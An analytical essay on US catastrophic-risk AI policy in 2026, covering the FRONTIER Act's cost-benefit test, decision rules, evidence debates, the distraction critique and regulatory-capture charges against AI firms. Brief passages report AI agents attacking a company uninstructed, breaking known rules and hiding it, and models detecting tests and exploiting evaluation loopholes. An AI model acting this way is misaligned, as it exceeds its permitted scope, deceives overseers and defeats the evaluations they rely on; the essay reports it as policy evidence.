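That competition would reward speed and low prices, which developers can see for themselves, much more than accuracy about rare disasters. Suppose a verifier judges that a model has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe when the true figure is 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is still 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so the verifier would probably keep its reputation and its license.

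Other groups think the bill leaves too much to developers. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would be the first to decide whether to release them. Even after a bad assessment, a developer would mainly have to explain in writing how it planned to respond, and later regulations would determine when it had to fix the problem. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

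### Three rules for deciding

Even if all four premises are true, a government still needs a way to weigh an uncertain disaster against more certain costs. The most common method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results to get each option's expected value, and choose the option with the highest total. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied this approach to asteroids, pandemics and other disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004).

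Posner also suggested working backward when the probability is unknown. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative. A government that refuses to spend $60 million a year to remove some risk of extinction is acting as if the annual chance were below one in ten million ($60 million divided by $600 trillion). Officials can then ask whether they believe the risk is that small.

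Expected value gives strange results when the stakes are large enough. Bostrom has suggested that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If so, a rule with one chance in ten billion of preventing extinction would save a million expected lives, and at $13 million a life it would be worth $13 trillion. Almost any restriction would pass such a test if its supporters could imagine a way it might prevent extinction. One could ignore very small probabilities, but any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

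The precautionary principle puts less weight on probabilities. Under a mild version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Rio environment summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strong version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who led the White House's regulatory review office under President Barack Obama, objects that the strong version rules out every option, because regulation has risks too. If a government bans an AI model that might have helped to find a new antibiotic, people may die of infections. The mild version avoids this problem but doesn't specify how much a measure may cost.

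Maximin is the most cautious of the three. Under it, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live this way. Someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago would have to take the dull job if getting to Chicago meant flying, because the plane might crash.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein nevertheless argues that maximin can make sense when the worst outcome is truly catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities to it, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Harsanyi's example of the traveler doesn't meet these conditions, since the risk of flying is well known and very small. Some AI risks may meet the first two. Whether the third is met depends on the rule, which is another reason to judge an incident-reporting duty separately from a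 ban.

In practice, American officials often apply cost-benefit analysis only to decisions to regulate. The White House reviews the major rules that agencies propose, but it does not make agencies justify a decision to propose nothing. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2023) recommended that federal guidance on these analyses clearly include catastrophic threats, even very unlikely ones. That change would help a good rule survive review, but it wouldn't require an agency to propose one.

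### The FRONTIER Act's test

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, uses a form of expected value to determine whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would kill one million people. At $13 million a life, close to the Department of Transportation's figure, the deaths would cost $13 trillion. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk then depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

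| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| 0.1% | $13 billion | Passes |
| 1% | $130 billion | Fails |

The break-even probability is $20 billion divided by $13 trillion, or about 0.15%. Economists could argue about the other figures, but doubling the benefits would raise the break-even point only to about 0.3%. The result depends more on the estimated probability, which is the figure people know least about. The researchers and superforecasters in the surveys differed by a factor of about 13, more than the gap between a pass and a clear failure in the table.

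The bill doesn't tell verifiers how to estimate the probability. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a license. If one firm's methods tended to give 0.1% and another's 1%, a developer with this model would have a reason to hire the first. The Commerce Department could reduce the problem by requiring all verifiers to use the same method for a given danger, or by having them publish a range and fail any model whose break-even point falls inside it. The second rule would be more cautious, but it could block many useful models if the ranges were wide.

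The test also doesn't account for whether a further precaution would be worth its cost. Suppose the model's risk is 0.1% and the developer could cut it to 0.01% by spending $1 billion on better safeguards. The expected cost of the catastrophe would fall by $11.7 billion, so the developer would be negligent under Learned Hand's rule if it didn't spend the money. But the model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without the better safeguards. The sponsors could combine the two rules by requiring that the benefits outweigh the risk and that the developer take any further precaution worth more than it costs.

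A third problem is that the test counts only harms that fit the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, but seems to count all of the model's anticipated benefits. If a model helped hospitals treat patients faster and occasionally gave a patient a fatal dose by mistake, the test would count the faster treatment but not the deaths.

Maximin would forbid releasing this model even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a trillion, because the worst outcome is a million deaths. Sunstein's limited version might not, because giving up $20 billion in benefits is a large loss, equivalent to about 1,500 lives at $13 million each. Trahan's rewrite may change the test, but any replacement that compares benefits with risks will require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

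### Waiting for better evidence

With numbers this poor, governments have to decide whether to regulate now or wait for better ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't assess which mistake would be worse.

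The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by Newsom's expert group under Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went further by arguing that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. It gave the example of nuclear weapons, whose effect on a city people could predict before one exploded there. It argued that modeling, experiments and the history of other industries can all justify a rule. The group was unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme AI risks are right, but thought that inaction would be very harmful if they are.

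The group drew some of its lessons from the tobacco and oil industries. Companies in both had good evidence that their products were harmful and kept much of it from the public, which delayed regulation for decades. The group therefore recommended more transparency, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 includes weaker versions of most of these measures.

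Researchers disagree about whether demands for evidence help or delay such rules. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and other researchers called in 2024 for AI policy to be based on a scientific understanding of the risks and of how well possible remedies work. Without that understanding, legislators may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a rule against releasing model weights would badly damage open research, so legislators should first find out whether the weights add much to what criminals can already do.

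Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favors doing nothing. The companies hold most of the relevant data and decide who may study their systems, so published evidence of danger may be scarce mainly because researchers lack access. Tobacco companies called for more research for years while people kept dying of lung cancer. Casper and his co-authors listed 15 policies meant mainly to produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and keeping records that investigators can examine. They argued that governments should adopt these policies first because the case for them doesn't depend on knowing how large the risk is.

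The two sides have since moved closer. In *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani, Li and others wrote that AI policy should draw on evidence and speed up its production. Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the 2026 international report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks governments for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". This is fairly common ground even in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

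The remaining dispute is about rules that restrict companies rather than inform governments. Bommasani's group would still want good evidence before a government blocked a model. Casper's group would reply that, for some dangers, there would be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happened.

### The evidence of 2026

The year's events strengthened the second premise most for cyberattacks. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI to help with their attacks, and that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the end of July, Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities and OpenAI's agents had attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The weaknesses in widely used cryptography followed in December. None of this killed anyone, but it's no longer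 reasonable to call a large cyberattack by AI hypothetical.

The evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons still comes mostly from tests. Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. That concern falls far short of proof that a novice could do it. A safe experiment can't fully settle the question, because testing every step would mean letting volunteers release a pathogen.

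On loss of control, the evidence now shows that AI agents sometimes break rules they understand, and hide it, to finish a task. This makes a weak form of Carlsmith's fourth claim easier to believe. It adds little support for the fifth, that such behavior will grow until humanity loses all power. The surveys of extinction risk predate these events, and repeating them would show whether experts have changed their minds but not whether they are right.

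Tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This weakens the case for postponing rules until tests show a clear danger, because that approach assumes the tests would detect it.

The public learned about most of this from companies that chose to disclose it or from victims such as Hugging Face. That supports Casper's point that governments need rules in order to get evidence.

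Bommasani and his colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments agree in advance on what they would do if particular evidence appeared. For example, a legislature might require a developer whose agents attack an outside company to stop similar tests until an independent investigator has found the cause. Skeptics who were confident that such an attack would never happen could vote for the rule without expecting it to restrict anyone. If a government had adopted that rule in 2024, it would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026, and no one would have needed to estimate the probability of extinction.

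## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Better evidence about catastrophe would not satisfy every critic, because some think governments are worrying about the wrong harms. AI is already hurting people, they argue, and talk of catastrophe distracts from it. This objection combines three claims that people often run together:

- hearing about catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms;
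- catastrophe takes up time that legislators would otherwise spend on present harms;
- the laws they pass as a result leave present harms out.

An experiment can test the claim about public worry. Testing the claim about legislators' time requires a record of what they worked on and some idea of what they would have done otherwise. Testing the claim about laws requires reading the statutes, including those that never mention catastrophe.

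### The critics' case

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter drew a reply three days later from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

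In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), she and her co-authors complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wanted developers to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and the moderators traumatized by filtering a model's output.

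In *Scientific American*'s *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna gave a longer list of harms, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in June 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

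Some critics add that the priorities are those of rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* points to Kenya, which was already dealing with misinformation campaigns before chatbots appeared. African governments seldom mention frontier risks in their speeches, which is consistent with this criticism.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes how stories about AI's future might constrain a government. It compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, with a manifesto by the technology investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute's statement of its research philosophy. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. If extinction is the default, central control of AI development looks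 like the only serious policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev see a trace of this reasoning in Biden's 2023 executive order, whose compute threshold treats danger as a matter of capability and leaves out labor and economic harms.

Three texts are a small sample, and the two researchers acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. Biden's order is also an awkward example, because other parts of it dealt with discrimination, fraud and workers.

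### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

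The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential threats, compared with the control group.

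| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses.

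Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it and, if anything, slightly more worried about AI in general. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction claim. That study tested 27 hypotheses, so one or two would probably have passed the usual 5% significance test by chance even if all of them were false. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051. The third study found a small rise. Its published figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

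The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. Respondents could also rate both extinction and discrimination as serious concerns, whereas a committee has to divide a limited number of hearing days between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction of individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unsettled.

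Campaigners against catastrophic risk may raise more concern about AI by talking about present harms than by warning of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health were more effective.

### What legislators spent their time on

Nobody seems to have counted the hours that legislators have spent on each kind of harm. The partial evidence suggests that catastrophe took up a modest share of their time early on. Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI in the Senate in 2023. One was on doomsday scenarios, and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

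Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave their warnings at these hearings, but one of the six was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. Leach agrees with the critics that the senators neglected present harms, such as automated scams against older people. Leach blames this on three ideas other than catastrophic risk: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must beat its rivals.

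The belief that nobody can stop AI also worked against action on catastrophe. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, dismissed a pause in AI development because he didn't think it would happen. Leach was looking for ideas that serve the technology industry, so another researcher might have sorted the same testimony differently. But state governments show similar optimism. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of states' reports on AI, found that 83% discussed benefits for government services and only 58% discussed the risks.

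Counts of state legislation cover much more ground.

| Count | Total | Laws on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiState, 2025 to November 21 | 136 laws | California's SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act awaiting signature |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 20 bills passed | SB 53 and RAISE |
| New York University, January to June 2026 | 109 laws | Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers |

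Few of the bills or laws in any of the three counts address catastrophic risk, but the share depends on what else each count includes. SB 53 and RAISE made up 10% of the bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which focuses on duties for private companies and excludes changes to criminal law. They would be about 1.5% of the laws in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), where 65 of the 136 concern deepfakes. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports the New York University count, which ends just before Illinois enacted its frontier law on July 6.

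Bills that failed follow much the same pattern. More than half of the 2025 bills fell into five areas: government's own use of AI, consumer protection, labeling, child safety, and biometrics including deepfakes (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, 2026). In 2026, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* named six more states with bills on catastrophic risk. Over the same period, legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

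The critics are right that some present harms get little attention. MIT's *Risk Subdomain* analysis used language models to sort about 1,000 policy documents, most of them from the US federal government. Environmental harm, the concentration of power and the risks of many AI agents interacting, the kind of danger behind the attack on Hugging Face, were among the least covered subjects. The most covered subjects included privacy, security flaws and transparency.

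These totals are a poor measure of effort. A law that adds deepfakes to an existing crime may take one hearing, while SB 53 followed a veto, an expert report and two years of lobbying. Two large bills could have used more of a legislature's time than 20 small ones. The totals also don't show whether legislators would otherwise have spent that time on a discrimination law or on other matters, such as housing or the budget.

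Defenders of catastrophic-risk policy argue that the total attention paid to AI risks isn't fixed. Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023) argues this partly from search and donation data, which showed that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. But ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI, and ethics groups might have gained more if they hadn't had to compete with talk of extinction.

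Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the distraction argument "largely unsupported". One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't neutral, but their evidence is easy to check. They point out that in 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. That is good evidence about the governor's priorities but weaker evidence about the legislature, which had spent months on SB 1047.

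### What the laws leave out

SB 53 covers hardly any of the harms on the critics' lists. Its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and its short list of causes, exclude them by design. The European Union includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, but American legislators have dealt with most such harms in separate laws, so one has to look at those laws too.

| Session | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
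| --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2025 | SB 53 | Chatbot safeguards for suicidal users and for minors; liability for services that support deepfake pornography; limits on price-setting software; disclosure of AI use in police reports |
| New York, 2025 | RAISE Act | Safeguards for users of AI companions who mention self-harm; a ban on software that helps landlords coordinate rents |
| California, 2026 | Customer checks by companies that make DNA to order | Human involvement in decisions to fire workers; child-safety audits for chatbots; efforts to reduce bias in software that advises doctors |

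California did reject some bills on present harms. In 2025 Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from firing people solely on a computer's decision, and a strict bill on children's chatbots. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) reports that he called the first bill's notice rules "unfocused" and feared that the second might keep minors from using chatbots at all. These are ordinary objections to regulation, unrelated to catastrophe. A year later he signed a revised No Robo Bosses Act despite opposition from the state's chamber of commerce, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

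Discrimination is the critics' strongest example. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring. The state then delayed the law and, in 2026, cut it back heavily. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protection across the states. During the same two years, three states enacted laws on catastrophic risk.

Still, a connection between the two trends is hard to find. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor IAPP names Colorado among the states considering catastrophic-risk bills. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, however, criticized Colorado's law by name and exempted child safety from its proposals for preemption. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have helped shift states toward child safety and other topics that both parties support. The evidence for this is also circumstantial, but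 federal pressure fits the pattern better than distraction does.

Federal legislation could create a more direct conflict. In a deal like the June 2026 discussion draft, which includes a freeze on state laws, Congress could give up state protections against smaller harms to get a rule against catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace much less state law.

Concern about present harms can also crowd out catastrophic risk, as when the White House left it off its March 2026 list of requests to Congress.

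### Do the two agendas share tools?

A common reply to the critics is that testing, incident reports and liability help with both kinds of harm. California offers some support for this. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), no other state requires both. A day earlier, Newsom had signed the state's laws on AI auditors, which Anthropic supported, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

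Liability rules can more easily address both present harms and catastrophes. Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from AI can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The rule covers a missed diagnosis as well as a cyberattack, and it has no minimum number of victims.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods. Nothing in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident clearly covers a death like his. Using the office that receives SB 53's incident reports to address present harms as well would therefore not help in such cases unless legislators also widened the range of reports it must collect.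 They could ask developers to report single deaths in a short form, without lowering the threshold for the heavier duties.

Expertise also transfers less easily than the reply implies. A biologist who can tell whether a model would help someone grow a virus may not know how to find bias in hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some priorities compete. For example, removing biased material from training data might do a lot to reduce discrimination but little to prevent a system from resisting control.

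Present harms and catastrophe are more closely linked if the first make the second more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other existential risks. Kasirzadeh later made a similar argument with the accumulative hypothesis. On that view, a law against disinformation would also help prevent catastrophe. However, a legislator who accepted this could justify almost any AI law as protection against extinction, and would still have to decide which to pass first.

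### Alliances in 2026

The two camps were never completely separate. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru signed a statement on AI harms in 2023, and that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, called for urgent attention to both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" when she shared it.

The overlap between the two concerns grew after the break-ins of summer 2026. On September 16, 20 organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, and the consumer groups Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They asked for binding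 federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and wanted states to keep the right to go further.

These groups would have little reason to sign if they thought catastrophe was a distraction from their own work. But DAIR and Data & Society did not sign. Data & Society, a research institute, had backed DAIR's reply in 2023, and its *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) called for rights-based regulation. The two groups may have disagreed, or perhaps nobody asked them.

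The letter's signatories also rank the two agendas. They describe standards and audits for advanced models as the minimum that Congress should pass, and list child chatbot safety among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The letter doesn't mention discrimination or labor. If Congress passed only the minimum, protection from all three kinds of harm would depend mostly on the states, so a children's group has as much reason as anyone to care about the letter's demand that Congress leave state laws alone.

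## Does catastrophic-risk regulation favour large companies or hold a country back?

Unlike the groups that signed the September letter, Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, and both have asked Congress to regulate them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks they have a commercial motive. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

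Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the officials who oversee it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. Sacks's charge is about an earlier stage, when companies promote fear of catastrophe to get laws that suit them. Such laws could help large developers in several ways:

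- audits and paperwork cost a startup a larger share of its revenue;
- safety duties are hard to meet for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or shut down other people's copies;
- a mild federal law can displace stricter state ones.

Companies would behave differently under each of these motives. A company that wanted to burden startups would support expensive requirements and oppose exemptions for small firms. If the aim were to hurt open models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would support regulation because they keep their best models closed, and Meta would oppose it because it has released the weights of many models. A company that wanted to escape strict state laws would oppose them and support a weaker federal replacement.

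### Who supported which bill

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 | Federal law, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Qualified support after changes | Endorsed | Criticized the first version, later backed the law | Circulated its own draft |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Could "live with it" after passage | Welcomed the final version | Lobbied for parts of the FRONTIER Act |
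| Google | Opposed | No public endorsement | No public endorsement | Demis Hassabis supports regulation in general terms |
| Meta | Opposed | No public endorsement | An industry group it belongs to called the bill unworkable | Spent heavily on the midterms |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public endorsement | No public endorsement | Musk backed Amodei's September call |

SB 1047 is the hardest case for the capture argument. Companies hoping to burden their rivals should have supported it, because it had the most expensive duties, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalize developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators narrowed that power, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

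SB 53 is more consistent with a commercial motive. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one added little work for it and might burden others more. But only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a framework, so the law could burden only rivals like Meta, which had already published its own after the Seoul summit. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", but of the 136 state AI laws MultiState had counted by late November 2025, only SB 53 dealt with catastrophic risk, and New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting signature.

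By 2026 the companies' positions looked more like the prediction about open models, with OpenAI now supporting regulation and Meta paying to resist it. In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. The Washington Examiner reported that month that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and a company that was sincerely alarmed, or that expected regulation anyway and wanted a say in it, would also have supported these measures.

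Malone News compares AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers of 1906, who gained from their own regulation. They wanted federal inspection because it reassured foreign buyers, and they got Congress to make taxpayers pay for it, while small competitors had to meet the same standards. Under the recent AI bills, however, developers would pay their own evaluators and small firms would be exempt.

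### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is better evidence than a speech or an endorsement because Anthropic chose the wording itself.

The draft is based on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released in June. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with a powerful model, $100 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would have no duties. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, so the company has since moved toward exempting more firms, whereas a company trying to burden startups would try to exempt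 fewer.

The exemption doesn't protect every newcomer. A laboratory that raised $3 billion and spent $1.2 billion of it on research each year would have to comply before it had sold anything. This is the kind of startup most likely to challenge Anthropic. There is still a good safety reason to include it, because an unreleased model can escape. The FRONTIER Act would exempt this laboratory from most duties until it had enough revenue.

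The grounds for blocking a model are much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above California's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A model that helped terrorists make a nerve agent apparently could not be blocked, although California's definition covers chemical weapons.

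The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The judge wouldn't ignore that harm entirely, having already had to find a risk of imminent catastrophe, but the instruction does favour the developer.

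Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department license its verifiers. The draft would override state laws on frontier-model disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but would leave child-safety laws and ordinary liability in place.

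This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from strict rules. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the draft failed that test because it was weaker than the June framework and, in places, than state law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from Bores and others.

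It is weaker evidence of a plan to hurt competitors, because OpenAI, Google and Meta would also have gained from the narrow grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic also had a more specific reason to fear officials, since the government had forced Fable offline in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall. He thought even someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. But he judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and criticized the lack of licensing.

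Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. He pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and would require developers to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino admitted the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

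### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed something much stricter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a general pause but outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access employees have. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency would set the safeguards required at each level of capability and could block models that lacked them.

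| Question | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks developers? | Auditors, and federally licensed verifiers for the largest | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government staff or licensed organizations |
| Who can block a model? | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A government agency |
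| On what grounds? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of three listed kinds | Unacceptable risk, or missing safeguards |
| Could states go further? | Not on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Not on those subjects, and they could not suspend models | Yes, in most areas |

Amodei also wrote that complying with the new law should not shield a company from liability, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That answers Sacks's earlier complaint that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

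Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. He wrote that the new duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He gave no figure for those costs. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 10% of a startup's revenue of $50 million but 0.01% of a larger company's revenue of $50 billion, so Sacks is right that fixed costs favor large companies. At $500 million, the revenue threshold Anthropic proposed, the audit would take 1%.

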